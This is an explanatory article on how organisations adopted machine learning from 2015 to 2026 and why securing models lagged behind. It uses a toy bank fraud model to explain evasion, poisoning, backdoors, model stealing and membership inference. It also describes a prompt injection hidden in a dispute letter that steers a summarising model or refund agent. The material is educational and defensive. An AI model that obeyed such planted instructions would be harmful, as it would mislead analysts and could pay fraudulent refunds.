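# How organisations adopted machine learning, and how its security became a priority, 2015 to 2026

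## What it means to secure a machine learning system

In machine learning (ML), developers fit a program's behaviour to data instead of writing it as rules. The fitted function, called a model, turns an input, such as a payment, a photograph or a question, into a prediction, text or an action. Some organisations used models long before 2015, in spam filters for example, but from about that year many more companies and public bodies began building them into their products and operations. Most of the early models were predictive, which means they classify, score or forecast. Since 2023 many organisations have also used generative AI models, which produce text, images or code.

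An ML system runs on computers and networks that need the same protection as any others. But an attacker can also work through the model itself, using its training data, the inputs it receives or the answers it returns, and may never have to break into a computer or network. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning, and much of its standard vocabulary comes from a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), attributes these attacks to ML systems' reliance on statistics and data, which opens routes that traditional software does not have.

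### A fraud model, from data to decision

A bank's model for stopping card fraud, for example, passes through four steps, and an attacker can exploit each of them.

| Step | What the bank does | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Gathers past payments and labels the ones that customers or investigators reported as fraud | Make payments, or file false reports, that end up in the data |
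| Training | Fits a model to the data with open-source code, perhaps starting from a model that another firm built | Tamper with the labels, the code or the borrowed model |
| Deployment | Connects the model to live payments | Shape a payment to look harmless; send test payments and watch the answers |
| Decision | Blocks the payment, allows it or hands it to an analyst, then keeps the outcome as new training data | Mislead the analyst, and so the next round of training |

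The model is a small part of the system. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) points out that some inputs to a working system never reach its model, for instance because they match a known pattern and a fixed rule handles them first. The paper also describes "invisible" ML systems, whose everyday users cannot tell whether, when or why the system acted. The bank's customers are in that position, since a refused card may mean a high fraud score, an empty account or a broken terminal.

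The notation here comes from *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022). Training a model $f$ means searching for numbers $w$, its weights, such that $f(X, w) = Y$ for past payments $X$ whose outcomes $Y$ the bank knows. The bank then relies on $f$ for payments it has not seen. Data that an attacker has altered is written $X^*$.

Suppose the fraud model looks at just three things (a real one would use far more): the amount $a$ in hundreds of pounds, whether the shop is new to the customer ($n$ = 1 or 0), and whether it is the middle of the night ($t$ = 1 or 0). It adds them up:

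$$\text{score} = w_1 a + w_2 n + w_3 t$$

Training has produced $w = (0.5,\ 2,\ 1)$, and the bank blocks any payment that scores above 4. A thief with a stolen card tries to spend £600 at a new shop at two in the morning. The score is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the bank blocks the payment.

### Five attacks

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gives the wrong answer. The thief comes back at noon and spends £200. Now the score is 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the payment goes through, as do two more like it. The weights $w$ are unchanged, but the input has changed from $X$ to $X^*$, and $f(X^*, w)$ is wrong. The attacker's options are limited because the altered input must still serve its purpose. A payment of one penny would also go through, but the thief would gain almost nothing. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes the same constraint for malware, which must still work after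 the attacker disguises it.

How hard evasion is depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate the smallest change to an input that will fool it, without testing it on the live system. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A program can easily send that many to an online service, but someone using a stolen card in a shop would struggle to make that many attempts.

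Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something wrong. A gang might open accounts and spend months making genuine night-time purchases at unfamiliar shops. If the bank retrains on enough of these, the weights could drift to, say, (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the original £600 payment would score 3.5 and pass undisguised. Other attackers try to make the model block so many honest customers that the bank has to switch it off. In a variant called a backdoor, the model behaves normally except when a payment contains a signal that the attacker planted during training, such as one particular amount at one particular shop. This requires the attacker to control both some of the training data and the live payment, a combination that Vassilev and colleagues find in no other type of attack.

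Model stealing means copying a model by querying it and training another on the answers. If the bank's system returned scores, three queries would be enough to steal this toy version. A £100 payment at a familiar shop by day scores 0.5, which is $w_1$, and two more payments would reveal the other weights. If the system returns only "approved" or "refused", the thief can still raise the amount step by step until payments are refused, which happens just above £400 at a new shop by day. A competitor might want the copy itself, while a fraudster would want it for practice, because an input that fools the copy often fools the original as well.

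Membership inference harms the people whose records a model was trained on. The attacker queries the model to find out whether a given record was in the training set. Attackers usually rely on the model's confidence, which tends to be higher for training records than for new ones. If a bank had trained a model only on customers it once investigated, a successful attack would reveal that the bank had investigated a particular person.

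Prompt injection works on models that follow instructions, so it does not affect the fraud model, which takes in only numbers. Suppose the bank adds a generative model that summarises customers' dispute letters for the analyst. A fraudster adds a sentence to the letter, in white type on white paper, telling the reader to describe the claim as genuine and urgent. Because the generative model receives the bank's instructions and the letter as one stream of text, it may follow the planted sentence as if the bank had written it. The more the model is able to do, the greater the possible damage. A summary can mislead an analyst, whereas an AI agent, a system that carries out several steps with tools and access rights, could pay the refund. NIST (2026) made attacks on agents the focus of the new draft of its taxonomy, released for comment in November 2026.

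### How this differs from ordinary security

Ordinary security deals with attacks that don't depend on a model, such as phishing, password theft and exploits of unpatched software. The bank's fraud system is open to all of them. An intruder with an analyst's password could raise the blocking threshold from 4 to 40 and do more harm than any payment designed to fool the model. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to existing cybersecurity taxonomies, but note that many AI systems are exposed to both kinds.

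Machine learning systems differ from conventional software mainly in how they can be repaired. In July 2001 a worm called CodeRed hit Microsoft's web server software through an error in a single line of code, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an interview study from Microsoft (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020). Programmers can find such a line, correct it and send out a patch. The £200 payment at noon exploits no such error. The code works as intended, and the weights fit the data. The bank can lower the threshold or retrain the model, but then it will probably refuse more honest customers.

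The bank also cannot buy a defence that is guaranteed to work. Modern cryptography often relies on algorithms that mathematicians have proved secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues write that the widely used ML algorithms have no such proofs, and that engineers adopt most defences because they seem to work. Researchers have since broken many of them. One pair got past ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and another team broke thirteen published defences. Training a model on altered examples with the correct labels does help, but it usually makes the model less accurate on normal inputs. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating.

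People also confuse attacks with ordinary failures. A fraud detection model gets worse when customers change their shopping habits, even though nobody has attacked it. Engineers often call such failures safety problems and use "security" only for intentional harm. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 people working with AI and found that respondents confused the two. Six of those who rated evasion as relevant did not consider it a security issue, and one attributed it to overfitting, which occurs when a model fits its training data too closely.

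Large developers of ordinary software typically follow a security development lifecycle, which builds security steps into each stage of making software, from rules for writing code and automatic checks to trial attacks before release and a plan for incidents afterwards. Microsoft's version grew out of a two-month halt to new development in early 2002, when its engineers fixed known security bugs. By 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues had counted 122 organisations that used the process in some form.

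### Three subjects under one name

"AI security" can mean at least three things, and surveys often mix them. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft of guidelines for organisations, separates them into Secure, Thwart and Defend.

"Secure" covers attacks on an organisation's own AI, such as the five on the bank's models. "Thwart" covers attackers' use of AI, such as cloning a customer's voice to talk the call centre into resetting a password. A bank can face this kind of attack even if it has never run a model. "Defend" covers an organisation's use of AI to protect itself, for example by spotting suspicious logins.

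A single system can belong under more than one label. The fraud model is AI for defence, which gives a thief a reason to attack it, so it also needs to be secured. Barbara Cuthill, one of the profile's authors, said in NIST's announcement that every organisation will eventually have to deal with all three.

The distinction matters when interpreting survey figures. If 80% of executives call AI a serious security risk, they may well be thinking of cloned voices and better phishing emails, so the figure doesn't show whether they protect their models. Interview studies can mislead in the same way. Grosse and colleagues cite one by Mirsky and others in which 22 organisations judged 24 of 33 "offensive AI" techniques a significant threat, but that finding concerns attackers' use of AI. Grosse and colleagues left offensive AI out of their own survey, and Apruzzese and colleagues put it outside their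 scope, because both papers were about protecting ML systems.

### From recognition to budget

An outsider can look for four signs that a firm treats the security of its models as a priority. Roughly from least to most demanding for the firm, they are recognition, meaning someone at the firm calls the risk relevant; mitigation, meaning the firm is doing something to reduce it; staff whose job includes the problem; and a budget for it.

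Organisations can consider ML security important without being equipped to provide it. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, and all 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to their business. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about protection, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems. Six of the 28, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff, though that doesn't mean they had done so. The sample was also tilted towards cautious organisations, since 22 of the 28 worked in fields such as cybersecurity, health care, banking and government.

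One reason for the gaps is that worry and action depend on different things. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, people reported more mitigations if their organisation had already seen someone get around an AI system, if they thought an attack likely, or if their organisation had progressed further with AI. Company size made no significant difference. People whose organisations had seen such an incident were not more concerned about any of the individual attacks. These are correlations in a sample recruited largely through online communities, and the survey counted measures as modest as documentation as mitigations. Still, they make it risky to infer how much an organisation has done from how worried its people are, or the reverse.

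Money is another reason, because every defence costs something to build and maintain. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that economics drives security decisions for both attackers and defenders. A security chief may believe that poisoning is a danger and still spend the next pound on preventing phishing. Conversely, a bank that rents its fraud model from a cloud company may get protections that nobody at the bank asked for, and a general security budget may pay for work on models without listing it separately.

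When adoption is growing fast, the share of firms that protect their models can fall even as the number that do so rises. Suppose 100 firms run models and 40 of them protect those models. A year later, another 100 firms have started running models, and 10 of them have protections. The number of firms with protections has risen from 40 to 50, but the share has fallen from 40% to 25%.

### Attack research in 2015

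By 2015 researchers had been attacking spam filters for more than a decade. Spam detection was among the first uses of ML in security and, according to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), was therefore among the first to be attacked. Biggio and Roli date the founding work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes would get a spam message past a filter while leaving it readable. The sender misspelled words that the filter treated as signs of spam and added words that it treated as signs of legitimate mail, starting with those that had the largest weights.

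Poisoning attacks followed. Vassilev and colleagues date the first cases to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. One well-known target was SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam. The attacker sends it messages containing a whole dictionary of words. Once the filter has trained on them, it treats ordinary words as signs of spam and sends legitimate mail to the junk folder.

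More complicated models can be attacked too, though early results suggested they might not be. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it. Their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of the malicious files past a nonlinear version, one that does more than add up weighted features. They suspected that its complexity was protecting it, but Biggio and Roli explain that the attack suited linear models and was not designed for nonlinear ones. Also in 2013, Biggio and colleagues used the gradient, which gives the direction in which a change to the input moves the output fastest, and followed it until nonlinear models, including neural networks, accepted malicious files. Šrndić and Laskov later used this method to defeat the sort of detector they had thought robust.

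Szegedy and colleagues reached a similar result from another direction. They wanted to understand what neural networks see in pictures, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter the network's answer:

$$\min_{X^*} \; d(X, X^*) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(X^*, w) \neq f(X, w)$$

where $d$ measures how far apart the two images are. They expected to find visible changes to the objects or the background. What they found was almost imperceptible to the human eye. Goodfellow and colleagues then showed that a single step along the gradient was enough to produce such an image, which made the effect cheap to reproduce.

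These papers made the field famous, but they were weaker evidence of danger than they may seem. In their basic form, both the Biggio and the Szegedy methods required full knowledge of the model, which a thief targeting a bank would not normally have. Biggio and Roli recount that the 2013 work by Biggio and colleagues also showed that an attacker can train a substitute on similar data, and that inputs which fool the substitute will very probably fool the target. That test still assumed the attacker knew what type of model the target was. Biggio and Roli also object that tiny changes measure how sensitive a network is, while a real attacker has no reason to keep the change tiny and would try to make the model's mistake as confident as possible. In any case, few firms ran neural networks of this kind in 2015. Even in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, which covered models of every kind,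 only 5.7% of respondents worked for an organisation that had had models in production for more than five years.

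## How machine learning entered organisations

There is no reliable figure for how many American firms ran machine learning models in 2015. Researchers had only small surveys and industry totals until the US Census Bureau added questions on advanced technology to its 2018 Annual Business Survey. *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms* (Zolas, Kroff and colleagues, 2020) describes the survey, which the Bureau sent in June 2018 to about 850,000 firms with employees, in every private industry except farming. The questions were mainly about 2017. The law required firms to answer, and 69% did.

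McElheran, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AI Adoption in America*, used the answers to measure five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles (driverless carts that move goods around a factory or warehouse). They counted a firm as an AI user if it used at least one of the five in production, and just under 6% did. 2.2% of firms used AI in more than a quarter of their production, and 1.1% were only testing it. Manufacturing and information companies led, at about 12% each. AI users were more likely than other firms to rely heavily on digital records and cloud computing (renting computers over the internet). Zolas and colleagues think firms may adopt these technologies in sequence, with AI last, but a single year of data can't show the order in which any one firm adopted them.

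### Counting firms and counting workers

McElheran and colleagues also give a second figure from the same answers: just over 18%, weighted by employment. Let $N$ be the number of firms, $e_i$ the number of workers at firm $i$, and $u_i$ equal 1 if the firm uses AI and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{share of firms} = \frac{\sum_i u_i}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{employment-weighted share} = \frac{\sum_i u_i e_i}{\sum_i e_i}$$

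In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, the 94 that don't use AI have 10 workers each, or 940 in total, and the 6 that do have 34 each, or 204 in total. The share of firms using AI is 6%, but the share weighted by employment is 204 out of 1,144, or about 18%. The weighted share includes everyone who works for a firm that uses AI somewhere, though most of them may never work with a model.

The gap in the real data comes from the very large firms. Most of those with more than 5,000 employees reported at least some AI use, and between 25% and 30% of the largest used it intensively. These firms employ a great many people but are few in number, so a plain count of firms mostly reflects small businesses. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, that 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees and together employ 26.6% of workers, while the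 0.9% with 250 or more employ 56.2%.

The share of firms is the figure to use for estimating how many management teams have to learn about securing models. The weighted share is better for estimating how much of the economy an attack could reach, because a bank with 50,000 staff also has a lot of customers. Neither figure measures how many models are in use, and a large bank may run many of them.

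### McKinsey's survey of executives

The best-known adoption figures come from the consultancy McKinsey, which has surveyed people in business about AI since 2017. *The state of AI in 2022* (McKinsey, 2022) covers the first six years, and *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) brings the series up to date.

| Year | Respondents whose organisation used AI | What counted as use |
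|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 20% | AI in a core part of the business, or at scale |
| 2018 | 47% | At least one AI capability embedded in processes or products |
| 2019 | 58% | As in 2018 |
| 2020 | 50% | AI adopted in at least one business function |
| 2021 | 56% | As in 2020 |
| 2022 | 50% | As in 2020 |
| 2023 | 55% | As in 2020 |
| 2024 | 72%, then 78% in a second survey | As in 2020 |
| 2025 | 88% | Regular use in at least one business function |
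| 2026 | 89% | As in 2025 |

The biggest jump, from 20% to 47%, came in 2018, when McKinsey relaxed its definition of adoption. A retailer with a single chatbot on its website would have counted that year, but probably not in 2017, when the use had to be central or at scale. The changed question therefore explains part of the increase McKinsey reported in 2022, when it wrote that adoption had more than doubled in five years.

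McKinsey also defined AI broadly. In 2022, 39% of AI-using organisations reported using robotic process automation, more than any other capability. This software repeats clerical steps, such as copying figures from one form to another, and usually follows rules written by people. Much of it isn't machine learning, so it has no training data for an attacker to poison.

In 2026, McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, and 36% of them said they worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP, which corrects for having too many respondents from one country but not for having too many from large companies. People interested in AI are probably also more willing to fill in an online questionnaire about it. Malik (2025), in *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America*, compared McKinsey's 78% with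 the roughly 7% of US firms that told the Census Bureau in spring 2025 that they used AI, and attributed part of the difference to the large companies in McKinsey's sample.

McKinsey's figure for AI adoption stopped rising between 2019 and 2022, going from 58% to 50%, up to 56% and back to 50%. Michael Chui, then a partner at the firm's research institute, thought some organisations were discovering how much they would have to change to use AI. McKinsey's consultants had met companies that expected a quick exercise and got discouraged.

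That may be right, but the first drop also coincides with the 2020 change in definition. Some of the later movement could be noise. Even a random sample of 1,492 people, the number who responded in 2022, could miss the true figure by about 2.5 points in either direction, and this sample was not random. Better evidence for a real pause comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, which recorded hardly any growth between 2021 and 2023, from 7.7% of enterprises to 8.1%, so the pause seems to have affected ordinary firms as well as McKinsey's respondents.

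Organisations that already used AI kept adding to it. The average number of AI capabilities they reported rose from 1.9 in 2018 to 3.8 in 2022, although McKinsey had also expanded its list of options from 9 to 15. By 2022 software engineers had become the AI-related role that these organisations hired most often, ahead of data scientists. McKinsey took this as a sign that they were moving from experiments to models inside working applications. The number of live models could therefore have grown even while the adoption rate stayed flat. Over the same years, McKinsey saw no substantial increase in work on AI risks.

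### Official counts since 2023

In September 2023 the Census Bureau began asking about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau sends the survey to about 1.2 million businesses, a different sixth of them every two weeks. At first it asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% by late 2025.

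This 3.7% is not directly comparable with the 6% from the Annual Business Survey, because the older survey covered a year instead of two weeks and included guided vehicles. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that firms had given up on AI.

In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to ask about AI "in any of its business functions", and reported use rose to 17.3% for the first half of that month. Allen compared industries before and after the change and found that reported use among manufacturers rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, which implies a move from less than 5% to about 12%. Many of these manufacturers were presumably already using AI in marketing or accounts, which the old wording had left out.

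The growth since then is not due to a new definition. In the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 24.6% of US firms used AI in some part of the business, according to Census data tabulated by the consultancy Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charted the results by firm size, averaging six surveys at a time. The rate was 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees, 23.3% among those with one to four, and lowest, at 21.1%, among those with five to nine. There may be another break in the data, because since 19 October 2026 the Bureau has had to ask about "Super Intelligence", following an executive order, although the new wording explains that the term used to be artificial intelligence.

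The survey has a low response rate, a weakness the Annual Business Survey didn't have. When the Bureau attached a longer set of AI questions in the winter of 2025–26, about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. The Bureau corrects for the firms that don't reply, but only as far as it can tell how they differ from the ones that do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, analyses the answers to the longer set of questions.

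Eurostat's series covers enterprises with at least 10 employees, so it leaves out the tiny firms that make up most of the American count. After the flat years up to 2023, AI use rose to 13.5% of these enterprises in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). Use varies widely by country and sector. Bulgaria was at 8.55% in 2025, while data.europa.eu, the EU's official data portal, reports more than 60% for the EU's information and communication sector. Finland reached 55% in 2026, up 17 percentage points in one year, and 83% among enterprises with at least 100 employees, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

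Here too, the share is higher when the question is broader. In a Eurobarometer survey from October 2026, 42% of small, medium and mid-sized EU companies said they used AI or "algorithmic management", meaning software that helps managers plan and assess work. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that most of the companies using these tools described their use as limited and experimental.

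### Four answers for the same winter

Around the end of 2025 a reader could find at least four respectable figures for AI use in the United States.

| Figure | What it measures | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Firms that used AI in a business function | Businesses, to the Census Bureau |
| 32% | Workers whose employer used AI in a business function | The same businesses, weighted by employment |
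| 41% | Workers who used generative AI at work | Workers |
| 78% | Workers whose employer used AI | Senior executives, to the Atlanta Federal Reserve |

Allen thinks survey estimates of AI use differ mainly because the surveys sample and count different things. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up about 90% of the Census Bureau's respondents but only 38% of the Atlanta Fed's. Large firms use AI more, so this difference in samples explains much of the gap.

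Weighting by employment can't explain the whole difference, because the 32% from Bonney and colleagues and the Atlanta Fed's 78% are both weighted that way. They are supposed to measure much the same thing, but they are 46 points apart. Respondents who didn't know whether their business used AI are also unlikely to explain the difference. They made up about 10% or 11% of the Census Bureau's sample, and counting all of them as users would raise the unweighted figure only from 18% to 28% or 29%.

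How people interpret "use" probably matters more. The Census Bureau originally wrote its question to catch significant use, and Allen suspects that respondents still read it that way. Executives may count much lighter use. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, the most common answer about time spent was an hour a week or less. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Allen adds that senior people may now feel some pressure to say their company uses AI. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, they may have felt the opposite pressure, because companies were worried about the security of the new tools.

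Payment records provide a check on adoption figures that doesn't rely on anyone's memory. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. But the data come from customers of Ramp, a corporate card issuer, and these are not a cross-section of American business. Payment records also give little information about how firms use what they buy.

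The low figures are closer to the number of firms that have built AI into their operations, and the high ones to the number where someone enters company information into a model. The difference matters for security because the two groups have different things to protect.

### Who controls the model

Models have come into organisations by five main routes, which differ in who trains the model and what the organisation can control. A bank that trained its own fraud model can retrain it, change its threshold and decide who sees its scores. A bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot can do none of this, although both count equally in adoption figures.

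| Route | Who trains the model | What the organisation controls |
|---|---|---|
| Built in-house | Its own staff, with open-source code | The training data, the weights, the threshold and who may query the model |
| Rented as a cloud service | Usually the cloud company | What it sends and what it does with the answers |
| Bought inside another product | The vendor or the vendor's supplier | The settings and the contract |
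| Brought in by employees | An AI company | Rules for staff, and which websites it blocks |
| Run as an agent | Usually an AI company | Instructions, tools and access rights |

Building models in-house became much easier around 2015. Google released its TensorFlow framework as open-source software in November of that year, and Facebook's PyTorch followed. These frameworks are libraries of ready-made code for designing and training models, so data scientists no longer had to program the mathematics from scratch. Helen Mayhew, a partner at McKinsey, recalled in 2022 that about five years earlier many organisations had been building separate models as experiments. Later they hired people to put the models to work. Among organisations that used AI in 2022, 33% had hired AI data scientists in the past year and 30% had hired ML engineers, who get models running reliably in live systems. These organisations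 used AI mostly for prediction, with 15% using it to model risk, 13% to predict when machines would need maintenance and 11% to analyse fraud and debt.

An organisation that builds its own model has the most control but also the most work. If someone poisons the training data for a bank's fraud model, the bank can search its records, remove the bad ones and retrain the model, but it has to do this itself. The framework still comes from outside, as does any pretrained model the bank starts from.

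Cloud services let firms that could not have afforded the computers adopt machine learning. Until the mid-2000s, according to Zolas and colleagues, only the largest and most technologically advanced firms could get the computing power that AI needs. Cloud companies then let customers pay for computing as they used it. A firm can rent machines and train its own model on them, which leaves it in control of the model while the cloud company maintains the hardware. Or it can send its data to a model the cloud company has already trained and pay for each answer. In that case, the cloud company holds the weights, chooses the training data and can replace the model with a new version, and the customer may not know what the model learned from. Zolas and colleagues also mention that cloud services fit a particular firm's needs less closely than its own systems do. A fraud model trained on other banks'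 customers would be an example.

Models inside purchased products are the hardest to count. An office manager who buys an email filter, a camera system or accounting software may get a model with it, or receive one in a later update, without deciding to adopt AI. The model can then be missing from the firm's answer to the Census Bureau and from its own list of systems to protect. *Adoption of AI by Firms* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2025) treats in-house development and acquisition from outside as separate kinds of adoption, but the headline statistics usually combine them. Finnish figures for data analytics, a related activity, give a rough idea of the proportions. In 2026, 43% of Finnish enterprises had their own staff analyse data and 23% had another organisation do it. Since 51% did analytics at all, at least 15% did both.

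In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build it with AI coding tools instead. Lieven Van der Veken, who co-wrote the report, says that until recently many leaders assumed AI was beyond their own technology teams. A firm that builds software this way usually doesn't control the model that wrote the code, though it does control the finished program.

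### Chatbots from below, agents from above

After ChatGPT launched publicly in late 2022, employees could use AI through a browser without any decision by their organisation. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. Workers sometimes used AI where the firm had not formally adopted it, and some firms had adopted it without their workers using it for tasks. Where workers used generative AI, the most common task was writing or editing (85%), followed by looking for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%).

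This also changed which parts of an organisation used AI. Manufacturing was one of the two leading sectors in 2017, but by 2026 Bonney and colleagues listed it among the laggards. By then, AI-using firms most often used AI in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), while production was among the functions least likely to use it.

An employer has little control over a chatbot that an employee uses through a private account. The employer has no contract with the AI company and no record of the conversations, and the employee decides which documents to paste in. Such unapproved use was common enough to show up in surveys in 2023 and 2024. Allen doubts that it still explains much of the difference between worker and company surveys, because so many executives now report AI use themselves, but considers it a real problem for organisations. Many employers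 have since introduced their own chatbots. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 47% of respondents said their organisation was scaling them, meaning it had moved beyond experiments and pilots. A company licence can give the employer a contract, settings and records, but the AI company keeps the weights.

Agents have mostly come in by management decision, and mostly at large companies. McKinsey counts a system as an agent only if it is based on a large general-purpose model and can work on its own. In 2026, 40% of respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Part of this growth came from agents that write software, which 31% of the larger organisations were scaling. Across all industries, respondents most often reported scaling agents in IT,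 knowledge management and software engineering.

Here control is split in an unfamiliar way, because the AI company trains the model but the organisation decides what the agent may access and do. The bank from the earlier example can't inspect the weights of a refund agent that runs on another company's model, but it can decide whether the agent only reads dispute letters or also pays out money, and up to what amount.

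Su, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype*, studied how companies adopt AI agents. They collected 234 practitioner talks given between September 2024 and September 2025, kept 138, and used language models to identify recurring themes, with people checking the results. Speakers cited falling model prices and pressure from senior management as reasons to start. Teams tended to add agents to existing software when it had interfaces an agent could use, and to build something new when they wanted the agent to handle unpredictable work with a lot of freedom.

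Conference speakers usually present successes, so the sample probably overstates how well agents worked. Some speakers still described unstable early deployments and projects that failed because they met no real business need. Teams increasingly responded by giving an agent simple tasks first, testing it thoroughly and letting it do more on its own only as it proved reliable.

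## Why security was left out when models were built

A bank that builds its own fraud model controls the training data, the weights and the threshold, but usually no single person controls all three. One group collects the payment data, another trains the model, another connects it to the live system, and a security team guards the network. An attack on the model can pass every group's checks, because the attacker may use only records, inputs and queries that look normal to the people who handle them.

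### Four teams and a missing task

The table below shows how a bank might have divided the work on its fraud model around 2018. It simplifies what practitioners have described in interviews, and in a small firm one person may do several of these jobs.

| Step | Who did it | What they checked | What they seldom asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Data engineers | Are the records complete and in the right format? | Did someone create these records to mislead a model? |
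| Training | Data scientists | How accurate is the model on past payments kept aside for testing? | How accurate is it when someone tries to fool it? |
| Deployment | Software engineers | Does the model answer quickly and reliably? | Is someone sending test payments to learn how it works? |
| Guarding the network | Security team | Are there intruders, malware or unpatched machines? | What is the model deciding, and on what data? |

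Suppose a gang poisons the model by making genuine night-time purchases at unfamiliar shops for months. The data engineers receive complete, correctly formatted records. The data scientists retrain the model and find it as accurate as before. The software engineers see that it responds on time, and the security team sees no break-in. Each team has done its work, but none was responsible for attacking the model before release or watching for attacks afterwards.

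Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023) and found this kind of separation in many of their workplaces. "We also don't know what other teams are doing," one engineer said. A data scientist was unsure whether the data engineers took any security measures, and a data engineer knew little about the models his data would feed. Several people assumed their data was safe because it was internal, but didn't know whether anyone had protected it. When asked who should defend the model, participants gave different answers, including the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department and the owner of the company. Only one of the 21 had a team dedicated to attacks on models.

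Organisations divide the work in many ways. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 people from 28 organisations and mapped who was responsible for the data, the model, the software that trains and updates it, its live operation and the finished product. Their list of responsibilities does not include defending the model. One organisation had a team of eight building a health product for a government client. The team had one data scientist, who felt somewhat isolated, and took its data from public sources. The team got feedback only when something went wrong.

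Another organisation used a model for quality control in a production process. Its staff supplied confidential data to four data scientists at a different company, who trained the model, ran it and returned its answers. Nahar and colleagues describe the relationship between the two firms as distant and formal. If someone had tampered with the data, the data scientists would have seen the effect on the model without knowing that a record was strange. The staff who might have recognised the record would not have seen its effect.

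The way data scientists are taught adds to the separation. In data science courses, students typically fit a model to a fixed dataset, without deploying the model or building a system around it. Software engineering courses deal more with deployment and trade-offs between competing goals. A data scientist can therefore learn to take the data as given, even though an attacker may be able to change it.

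It was common, though not universal, for nobody to be responsible for a model's security. In *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) asked 83 practitioners who was responsible for the security of their models. Most named themselves, a group or a designated expert, but at companies of every size some answered "nobody". Others said it was the job of whoever deployed the model, or of the IT department. The answers don't show whether the person in charge knew about attacks on models or only kept the server patched.

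### Microsoft's 28 organisations

For the Microsoft study, Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organisations. In some smaller organisations, these two worked in the same team or were the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees. The researchers chose organisations whose use of machine learning was fairly mature, and all 28 were familiar with the security development lifecycle for ordinary software.

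Of the 28 organisations, three said they secured their ML systems, 22 said they did not, and three government bodies gave no usable answer. Only five had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and six were ready to assign staff. One security analyst said that the main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

Siva Kumar and colleagues write in one place that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools, and in another that 22 of 25 did. The first figure may come from adding the three government bodies to the 22, though they don't explain it. Even the lowest reading, 22 of 28, is 79%, so most of the organisations lacked the right tools either way. The table of sectors adds up to 29 organisations instead of 28. The extra one is in the security-sensitive fields, for which the text gives 22 organisations and the table 23, so perhaps one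 organisation belonged to two fields.

More importantly, the Microsoft paper uses the same 22 organisations to answer two different questions, whether they had the right tools and whether they secured their ML systems at all. A bank can lack specialised tools and still have an analyst review doubtful payments, which makes some attacks harder. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) found several such cases in 15 interviews at European start-ups for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*. Eight people mentioned measures that can hinder attacks on models, such as human review or retraining, but many had introduced them for other reasons. The Microsoft figure may therefore correctly show that few organisations had planned any protection, but understate how much they had by accident.

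The researchers also asked each organisation which attack would affect it most.
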